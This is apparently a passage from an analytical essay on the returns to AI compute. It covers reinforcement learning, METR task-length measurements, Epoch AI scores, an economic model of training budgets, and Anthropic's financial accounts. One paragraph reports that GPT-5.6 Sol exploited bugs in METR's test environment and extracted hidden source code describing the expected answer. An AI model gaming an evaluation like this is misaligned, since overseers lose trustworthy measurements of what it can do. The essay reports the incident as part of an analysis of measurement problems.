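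The deal is evidence of weak returns at the developer renting out the chips, but Anthropic's willingness to pay $15 billion a year shows strong demand there, and the chips stay in use. If returns were falling across the industry, several developers would be trying to rent out capacity at the same time, and they would have to keep cutting prices to find customers.

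## What more compute has bought since 2024

Spending in a race is weak evidence about returns, so finding out whether more compute still improves models requires looking at the models themselves. In November 2024, press reports suggested that more compute no longer improved them.

The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had disappointed people inside the company. Altman had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who tried it said it was better, but that the gain was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It was stronger at language, perhaps no better at coding, and possibly more expensive to run. One suspected cause was a shortage of good training text. OpenAI had added text written by earlier models, which made Orion resemble them.

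The same week, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Futurism quotes him as saying "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery". His view carried weight because few people had done more to promote scaling. But his new company had far less money than OpenAI and stood to gain if investors came to value ideas over chips. He was also talking only about pretraining, and told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

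OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how much better it was. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by assuming that each model has a single underlying ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then finding the values that best fit all the results. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, about 8 points above the version of GPT-4o released three months earlier. That was a smaller gain than the previous one, as the employees had said. GPT-4 had scored 13 points above a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

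GPT-4.5 did badly as a product. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens of input. Its reasoning model o1, released ten weeks before GPT-4.5, scored 142.7 and cost $15. In April 2025 GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5's score for $2, and OpenAI soon stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's loss, so outsiders can't apply Branwen's test of whether it fell short of the scaling law. But they can see that using compute for reasoning models was producing larger gains for less money.

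### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

That other way starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. For reasoning models it works roughly like this:

1. Developers take a pretrained model and collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known solutions or code with tests.
2. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including its reasoning.
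3. The program marks each attempt right or wrong.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failed ones less likely.
5. The developers repeat this, moving to harder problems as the model improves.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its earlier model V3 and released both, which makes the effect of the additional training unusually easy to see. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 139.7. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million and the additional training for R1 at $294,000, not counting earlier research. Spending about 5% more therefore raised the score by 6.6 points, which is most of the gain OpenAI made between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, since R1 also writes far more tokens per answer.

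Reinforcement learning, though, gives a model far less feedback per unit of compute than pretraining does. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training on it takes another 6. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, it processes 640,000 tokens and receives 64 verdicts, one per attempt. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would give it 640,000 predictions to correct and use three quarters of the compute.

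The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. An attempt at a large programming job might run to a million tokens and produce only one pass-or-fail result, unless the developers can give credit for partial success. Harder problems also take more compute. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries needs 100 attempts, on average, to produce one success to learn from, and a model that solves it once in 10,000 tries needs 10,000.

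### Longer reasoning

A model trained this way also learns to use more compute when it answers. It can split a problem into steps, check its work, and abandon an approach that isn't working. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said at a conference in October 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

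The compute needed for an answer grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens the model writes, but accuracy grows much more slowly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy rose by the same amount each time compute grew by the same factor. The second ten-point gain might therefore take ten times as many tokens as the first, and the third a hundred times as many.

Developers can also have a model try a problem several times and use a checker to pick out a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem with p = 10%, ten attempts raise the chance of success to 65% and 44 attempts raise it to 99%. For one with p = 0.1%, 44 attempts raise it only to 4%. A benchmark contains both kinds of problem, so its score rises quickly while the model is solving the easier ones, then slowly. *Two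 AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for the whole benchmark as log(pass rate) ≈ ak^b, where a and b are negative. The pass rate keeps rising toward 100%, but each further gain takes more attempts than the last.

A developer pays for training once, but long reasoning costs money every time a model uses it, so the gains are expensive for ordinary use. But customers can save long reasoning for questions that are worth it, and developers can train their next model on solutions that took the current one a long time to find.

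### Ord's argument that the cheap gains are over

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had looked cheap only because developers had started with so little of it. He estimated that they had already increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training a model. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by roughly a million.

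Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining costs $100 million. Raising spending on reinforcement learning from $1 million to $10 million increases the total bill by 9%. Once reinforcement learning also costs $100 million, the same tenfold increase takes the bill from $200 million to $1.1 billion. The second increase raises the total much more because reinforcement learning already makes up half the budget, not because its returns have fallen.

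Ord has also studied the cost of running AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Fogelson and colleagues cite his December 2025 analysis as finding that extra inference compute brings sharply diminishing returns on long tasks. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar pattern in an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while people would have achieved about 4% with the full budget. The agents were good value only on small budgets, up to $3,300 at best.

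The first of two good replies to Ord is that expensive gains become cheaper. GPT-5.2 Pro, a premium model from December 2025, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Seven months later, OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156.2. If last year's best performance keeps reaching budget models this quickly, the price of long reasoning at the frontier matters less for most customers.

The other reply is that progress has shown no sign of slowing since he wrote. If reinforcement learning had reached half the cost of training by October 2025, a slowdown might have followed soon afterward. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 13.7 points from September 2024 to October 2025, or about 13 a year, and by 12.2 points in the eight months from then to June 2026, or about 18 a year. The scores are uncertain by around 3 points either way, so the acceleration may not be real.

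Neither reply refutes his arithmetic. Developers may have kept up the pace by paying the higher price, and the index wouldn't register that.

### The record to December 2026

The best-known evidence on AI progress is now METR's measure of task length, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

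The table's task lengths come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and its scores come from Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Release | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – | 150.0 |
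| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 155.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | – | 162.5 |

In the original paper, the 50% task length doubled about every seven months. METR's current fit for models since 2023 puts the doubling time at 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert. This raises annual growth from about threefold to about sevenfold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no evidence that the exponential growth is slowing.

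The latest figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, but Metavert notes that only five take 16 hours or more. So the set can't show whether a model that completes nearly all of it has a time horizon of 15 hours or 50. The estimate for Mythos Preview ranges from 8.5 to 55 hours. David Rein, who works on the measurements, called the one for Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy".

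Cheating also makes task lengths harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting those runs as failures gives a task length of 11 hours, leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The best-known measure of AI progress has therefore had no reliable new reading at the frontier since the spring of 2026. This gap reflects a failure of the test and isn't evidence that the models have stopped improving, but nobody can use METR's trend to show that they improved in the second half of the year.

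METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the results as a whole. Even so, opinions among programmers shifted. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

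Epoch AI's index avoids some of these problems because it draws on many tests. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. It also checked whether other measures agree. Three of the four it examined are consistent with a jump and a faster trend for reasoning models, while the fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems, shows no acceleration.

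More reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so these trends can't show how much each contributed. Bengio and colleagues conclude that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining, but that more compute for pretraining still helps. Sutskever's remark therefore looks half right, since pretraining still produces gains but is no longer the main source of them.

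Capability was still rising in the autumn of 2026. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for the lead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. By June Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

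In November, as Understanding AI reported, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, according to his account in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work a model can do may be growing faster than ever even if its FrontierMath score rises only from 88% to 95%, which on its own would make the model look close to its limit.

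### Why a score can flatten while task length keeps growing

Fogelson and colleagues explain how both impressions can be true of the same models. They start with the chance, ε, that a model makes an error at each step of a task. Under the scaling law, ε falls as a power of compute, and with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The model's success rate on a task that needs T steps without an error is (1 − ε)^T. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, the longest task that the model completes half the time has roughly 0.69/ε steps.

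The table applies these formulas to a model that starts with an error rate of 1%, on a benchmark whose questions each take 100 steps.

| Training compute | Error per step | Benchmark score | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 90 | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 8,100 | 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |
| 729,000 | 0.125% | 88% | 554 steps |
| 66 million | 0.0625% | 94% | 1,109 steps |

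The score rises by 24 points, then 17, 10 and 6, so a plot of it would bend toward its ceiling, much like Shukla's plot of MMLU-Pro. The same fall in errors would appear as a doubling every time if task length were plotted instead.

Task length also shows diminishing returns, because each doubling in the table takes 90 times as much compute as the one before. Task length grows steadily over the years only if compute grows exponentially.

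The paper uses this to ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. It compares a developer that keeps raising its spending with one on a fixed budget, which benefits only from better chips and algorithms. The researchers call a metric "meek" if the gap between the two eventually vanishes. For a metric P, starting compute C₀ and any growth factors b > a > 1, that means

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t grows

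Any metric with a ceiling is meek, because both developers end up close to the ceiling. A metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which hardly grows at all. The researchers call all other metrics, including task length, "mighty".

They illustrate this with METR's original trend, assuming that a developer on a fixed budget progresses at 55% of the trend's pace. On tasks that take a person one hour, their formula shows the gap in success rates between this developer and one on the trend shrinking from 22 percentage points in March 2025 to less than 3 in March 2033. Over the same period, the gap in the length of tasks their models can complete grows from 42 minutes to about 14,000 hours. These numbers are stylized and are not forecasts.

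Which metric matters depends on what a customer wants. The paper describes a hypothetical software engineer who has to check an agent's code every few hours. Once the agent nearly always gets a few hours' work right, this engineer gains little from a better one. Another engineer, who wants to hand over the longest job possible, keeps benefiting from improvements. Chess engines show this in practice. They still get stronger with more compute, but an engine on a cheap smartphone can already beat every human player, so the improvement stopped mattering years ago to anyone who only wants to beat people.

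The theory calls for some caution because it gets the shape of the METR trend right but not its speed. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as Forethought estimates, the scaling exponent implies that task length should grow about 1.5-fold a year. The measured growth is three- to sevenfold a year. Something other than lower prediction error must account for most of that growth, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, since it can teach models to notice and fix their own mistakes.

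A metric can stop rising even if it has no maximum. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this happens in several board games, where extra thinking time eventually stops improving a program's rating. So the continued growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is a finding about AI, not just a product of how METR measures it.

### What each gain cost

There is strong evidence that capability kept rising, but much weaker evidence on how much compute each gain took, because the leading developers no longer publish how much they use for training. OpenAI stopped publishing this with GPT-4. Developers of open-weight models still publish parameter and token counts, from which anyone can work out the training compute.

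The table lists the few figures available for final training runs. Where a developer has not given a cost, the calculation assumes that an H100 chip runs at 40% of its peak speed and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the prices Denain and Wu used.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run | Epoch AI's index | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | not published | over $100 million | 126.2 | Altman's statement |
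| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 4 × 10²⁵ | $40–80 million | 129.0 | Calculated from published size and data |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | about 3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million | 133.1 | DeepSeek's own figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | perhaps 10²⁷ | $1–2 billion | – | Outside guess, then calculated |

The guess for Mythos Preview comes from an online commentator who worked back from Anthropic's total supply of compute, so it could easily be off by several times. The guess does fit the longer trend. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that spending on the largest training runs has tripled every year. At that rate, GPT-4's $100 million would grow to about $3 billion by April 2026. Stargate's Abilene site could supply 10²⁷ FLOP in about four weeks.

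DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, beat it with about a tenth of the compute. With differences that large between developers, outsiders can infer very little about a model's training compute from its score, or about its score from its compute. Forethought thinks better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for each level of quality, but that reaching the next level still takes as large a multiple of compute as before. But Fogelson and colleagues cite newer work in which much of the progress in algorithms changed the scaling exponent, so that larger training runs gained more from it than small ones. If that is right, returns to scale have been improving.

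If spending on the largest runs did triple every year, it would grow tenfold in just over two years. In that time, scores on Epoch AI's index would rise about 13 points at 6 points a year, or about 29 at the reasoning models' rate of 14 points a year. By this rough calculation, the gain for each tenfold increase in the cost of a final run may have more than doubled since 2024, which is the opposite of what someone expecting a plateau would predict.

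That calculation covers only final training runs, which were about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The rest may have grown faster. It also leaves out what testers spent on inference. Epoch AI ran every model on FrontierMath at its maximum reasoning effort, so part of the rise from under 10% to 88% may reflect longer and more expensive answers.

METR, an outside group, got better data by spending 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal records, including its training compute, algorithmic progress and spending on AI agents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and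 attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

This suggests that Anthropic was getting more improvement from each increase in training compute than it had a year earlier. Training compute could still have grown at its old pace and contributed as much as ever, with the AI assistance adding further improvement. That assistance also uses compute, which is counted under inference.

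Outsiders can't check this. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. He adds that someone looking only at the released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

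## How much training is worth buying

A company that can train a better model still has to decide whether the improvement will earn back its cost. Hao and Merrill built their economic model to answer that question. It describes a company with no competitors that trains one language model, sells its output by the token, and tries to maximize profit.

### Quality, demand and profit

The company first chooses how large a model to train and how much text to use:

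quality = min(aN^α, bD^α)

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and α is about 0.3. The smaller of the two terms determines quality, so a larger model is no better unless it also gets more text. The numbers a and b rise as developers find better training methods.

Training compute is proportional to N × D, the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Ten times the compute is enough to train a model with about 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the text, which raises quality by 41%. Doubling quality takes about 100 times the compute.

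Customers pay only for a model that is good enough for their work. The price of a token therefore rises with the number of customers the model satisfies, and falls as the company sells more tokens:

price = ω × f(quality) − δ × T

T is the number of tokens sold, ω and δ describe the size of the market, and f is the value customers place on quality:

f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast the value of extra quality falls. At γ = 0 the formula becomes the natural logarithm. The table shows how much value each doubling of quality adds, starting from a quality of 1.

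| γ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.8 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 2.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

At γ = −1, value is proportional to quality. Hao and Merrill don't consider a lower γ, because economists usually assume that each improvement in a product is worth no more than the last. They think γ = 0 is a reasonable default but are very unsure about it. Altman's claim that value grows faster than intelligence would probably need a γ below −1.

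Profit is revenue minus the cost of compute:

profit = price × T − (6ND + 2NT) / H

H is hardware efficiency, the number of FLOP a dollar buys. The first term in the brackets is training compute and the second is inference compute, so a larger model costs more to train and to run.

If running costs are small and the value of its tokens doubles, the company does best by selling about twice as many at about twice the price, which raises revenue about fourfold. So at γ = −1, the best case the model allows, 100 times the compute quadruples revenue and ten times the compute doubles it. The company may still want to spend more each year, because cheaper chips and better methods let each dollar buy more quality.

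### When compute or text is the limit

When training text is plentiful, the most profitable training budget can grow as hardware improves. Cheaper compute makes a larger model worth training, and if customers value the extra quality enough, the company spends more in total.

Once a company has trained on all the text it has, the same improvement in hardware reduces its spending. A larger model would be no better, so the company buys the same training run for less money. The best budget is proportional to D²/H, where D is the amount of text and H is the computation a dollar buys. With D fixed and H growing 1.37-fold a year, the budget would fall by 27% a year.

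That result depends on the strict form of the quality formula. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger model trained on the same text still does a little better, so a real company would have some reason to keep enlarging its models. The company could also find other data, such as its model's successful attempts at a task.

Hao and Merrill then compared the case where text is plentiful to actual trends. They couldn't solve the general problem exactly, so they derived upper limits on how fast the most profitable training budget can grow. Using Epoch AI's estimates, they assumed that hardware efficiency improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Under these assumptions, the limit is 4.11-fold growth a year at γ = 0 and 7.59-fold at γ = −1.

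They compared these ceilings with the current growth in training compute, which is fivefold a year. At γ = 0, that growth is too fast to maximize profit, and it becomes consistent with maximum profit only when γ falls to about −0.77. If hardware stopped improving, the ceilings would drop to 3 and 4.66, both below five. In that case, they concluded, Dettmers would be right that developers could not profitably keep up the current pace.

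### Checking the comparison

The comparison mixes units, because the model defines the training budget in dollars but the fivefold trend is in FLOP. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute every year, spending needs to grow only 3.65-fold a year for compute to grow fivefold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a similar growth rate for the cost of training, 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on all compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

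Growth of 3.65 is below the ceiling of 4.11, which seems to reverse the finding at γ = 0. The break-even value of γ moves from −0.77 to −0.62. The ceilings for γ = −1 also contain small arithmetic errors. With α = 0.3 they should be 8.62 instead of 7.59, and 4.80 instead of 4.66 with stalled hardware, but these corrections don't affect any of the conclusions.

However, the reversal doesn't hold up. A company that stays below the ceiling may still be spending far too much, because the ceiling can be well above the most profitable budget, as it clearly is at γ = 0. At γ = −0.3, customers value better models more, which should justify more training, yet the general formula gives a ceiling of only 2.1.

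A better method is to calculate the most profitable budget directly, which is possible in the long run, when quality is high and running costs are small compared with revenue. That budget hardly grows at γ = 0, grows at the actual rate of 3.65-fold a year at a γ of about −0.82, and grows 5.5-fold a year at γ = −1. So Hao and Merrill were right that spending is growing too fast at γ = 0, although their comparison doesn't show it.

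A larger problem is how Hao and Merrill count better methods. Epoch AI's threefold estimate means that developers can reach the same performance with a third of the compute. Hao and Merrill instead triple the product of a and b each year. Because a and b multiply quality rather than compute, tripling their product raises quality by 73%, which would otherwise take 39 times the compute. Tripling the compute raises quality by only 18%.

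Correcting this makes the calculation simpler. Effective compute per dollar grows 3 × 1.37 = 4.11-fold a year, and revenue grows as effective compute to the power s, where s = −αγ. The company wants the spending C that maximizes

K × (4.11^t × C)^s − C

where K is a constant and t is the time in years. The best C grows by a factor of 4.11^(s/(1−s)) a year. At γ = −1, s is 0.3 and spending should grow 1.8-fold a year, about half the actual rate. With the higher exponents of the re-estimated scaling law, it should grow 2.2-fold.

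| Calculation | Yearly growth at γ = 0 | Yearly growth at γ = −1 | γ that fits the actual trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings as printed, compared with compute | 4.11-fold | 7.59-fold | −0.77 |
| Ceilings recalculated, compared with dollars | 4.11-fold | 8.62-fold | −0.62 |
| Best budget, solved directly | almost none | 5.5-fold | −0.82 |
| The same, with better methods counted as extra compute | almost none | 1.8-fold | −1.6 |

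No value of γ that Hao and Merrill allow would justify the current growth in spending under the last calculation, which is the most defensible. A value of −1.6 is well outside their range. It means that ten times the effective compute triples revenue instead of doubling it, which isn't an absurd thing for an AI company to expect.

If hardware stopped improving, the best budget at γ = −1 would grow 1.6-fold a year. Compute would grow at the same rate, because a dollar would no longer buy more of it each year. Dettmers's conclusion therefore looks stronger on the corrected figures than on the printed ones.

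### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a market of fixed size, so it leaves out customers who discover AI late and firms that take two years to reorganize around an AI model they could already have used. If revenue from an AI model of unchanging quality grew by about 60% a year, the present growth in training spending would be optimal at γ = −1. For the same to hold at γ = −0.5, that revenue would have to grow 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's total revenue has roughly tripled each year, so growing adoption could plausibly account for the whole gap. But spending justified this way would have to slow once most potential customers had adopted AI.

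Hao and Merrill also leave out competition, and other economic models differ on its effect. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI developers and their energy supply. In its model, competition can make revenue rise more slowly with capability when two developers scale up together, which would reduce what each gains from training. The Red Queen effect that Zhang and Zhang describe would instead give each company a reason to keep training, even if the industry as a whole earns little from the improvement.

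Market data don't fit the assumption of a single seller. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found frequent turnover among the leading models and no model that dominated across all uses. A model that leads only briefly has less time to earn back its training cost. Their preliminary estimate of short-run price elasticity was just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and barely increases revenue.

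The model also leaves out the benefits of longer reasoning. Its measure of quality depends only on parameters and training text, so extra reasoning tokens would add cost without improving the answer. It isn't clear whether including these benefits would make training more or less worthwhile. A company could use longer reasoning in place of a larger training run, but a better-trained AI model may also benefit more from longer reasoning.

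A more capable model can also help its developer train the next one. Hao and Merrill acknowledge that they leave out this effect, which would make training more valuable than their formula suggests. If METR is right that AI assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the omission already matters.

The economic model counts only the compute for the final training run. In its long-run solution, the company should spend a share s of the AI model's revenue on that run, and s is at most 30%. OpenAI earned about $6 billion from GPT-5, which would justify a final run of up to $1.8 billion. OpenAI had spent roughly $5 billion on research and development beforehand. If the final run took about a tenth of that, or $500 million, it was well within the limit. But a company that spends heavily on failed experiments can run out of money even if it never spends too much on a final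 run.

### What better models are worth at work

The value of γ depends on how much customers gain from better models. The closest measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, and randomly assigned each person to one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or to a control group without AI.

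The participants, most of them recruited online, had to earn over $40,000 a year and pass a screening test that about 90% of applicants failed. Tasks such as revising an investment report, analyzing a statistical test or preparing a project schedule took them about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work, and participants were paid $15 for each acceptable submission, or $30 if it scored at least 5 out of 7.

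Access to any model raised base earnings from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, or 81%, and the average grade by 0.6 points. Average time fell much less. People with AI finished about two and a half minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both can be true because a few people who finish very quickly can raise average earnings per minute a lot without reducing average time much.

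Newer models saved more time. Merali estimates that each year of progress cut the time per task by 8%, a barely statistically significant result (p ≈ 0.04). But he counted the control group as if it had used a model from November 2022, so the 8% partly reflects the difference between having AI and having none.

To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Merali looked only at AI users and compared how long they took with the training compute of the model they used. Their times were about 6% shorter for each tenfold increase in compute. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which works out to a reduction of 4.8 percentage points a year. He attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better methods.

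This split is very uncertain. The compute result could easily have arisen by chance (p ≈ 0.31), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 16% saving to a 6% loss. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods, so some of the gain credited to compute may come from those methods. Merali named the relationship between productivity and compute as his main test in a trial registration from May 2025. The registration appears to be for this experiment, although the paper cites a different registration number.

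Merali (2024) found a larger effect in an earlier experiment with 300 translators, who worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in compute and also received higher grades.

AI helped much less on agentic tasks, which required several steps with outside tools, such as building a schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Access to AI raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on other tasks and $0.34 on agentic ones. Each year of progress cut the time taken by 10.7% on other tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones, though the second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

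However, the gap between those two yearly rates is not robust. When Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds and abilities, the rates were about 10.4% and 9.6%. His participants also used a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about the agents that companies sell now.

Merali projects that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. He starts from the 81% gain in earnings per minute and assumes that task times keep falling by 8% a year. If he had started from the roughly 9% reduction in average time, the same method would have given a ten-year productivity gain of just under 8%. Either would be a large gain for the economy, but because of competition, most of it could go to customers instead of AI developers.

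The experiment also gives a rough value for γ. If customers pay in proportion to the time a model saves them, a 6% reduction in time for each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a γ of about 0.2 in Hao and Merrill's formula. The translators' result corresponds to about 0.4. When γ is positive, the value of quality approaches a maximum, so the most profitable training budget would shrink over time.

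But measuring time saved on fixed tasks almost guarantees this result, because nobody can save more time than the task takes. It also leaves out what customers would pay for work they could not do before or no longer have to supervise.

On tasks that didn't need tools, the average grade of models working alone rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved weak models' work but made the strongest models' work worse. A customer who keeps rewriting the output therefore has little reason to pay for a better model, except to save time, while one who lets the model work alone gets the full benefit of the extra training.

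## What the developers' accounts show

Company accounts record what customers paid for AI, while economic models and experiments can suggest what better AI should earn. Until recently, outsiders had to rely on leaks and estimates. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on November 2 and announced on November 20 that it had completed the share sale (Anthropic, 2026).

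Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Compute is its biggest expense. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of 2025, or 201% of its $1.16 billion revenue. In the first half of 2026, compute cost 55% of revenue.

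The table also includes the operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. The full-year figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The quarterly compute costs are calculated from totals and ratios that Anthropic published.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
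|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% | −$2.1 billion |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 159% | −$8 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | about $9.8 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

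Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending was 4.3 times what it had been a year earlier, while its revenue was about 13 times as high. Altman's argument for investing ever more requires revenue to grow at least as fast as spending. Anthropic easily met that condition in those nine months, whereas OpenAI only just met it between 2023 and 2025.

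Anthropic also did better than the company in Amodei's example, which lost more money every year because each new model cost far more than the last one was earning. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for all its operations, including research on future models.

The accounts can't show how much of the growth came from better models. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites a calculation by the former Wall Street analyst Henry Blodget that Anthropic's revenue grew 88% in February 2026 alone. Claude Code, its programming agent, had been available for about a year by then, but Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, and METR's estimate of the longest task Anthropic's models could complete rose from about 5 hours to 12. This would fit the idea that value jumps when a model becomes good enough for a new kind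 of work. Anthropic also credits lower prices, pointing out that quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% after it cut the price of a model launched in November 2025.

### Why the net loss was so large

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment on its financing agreements.

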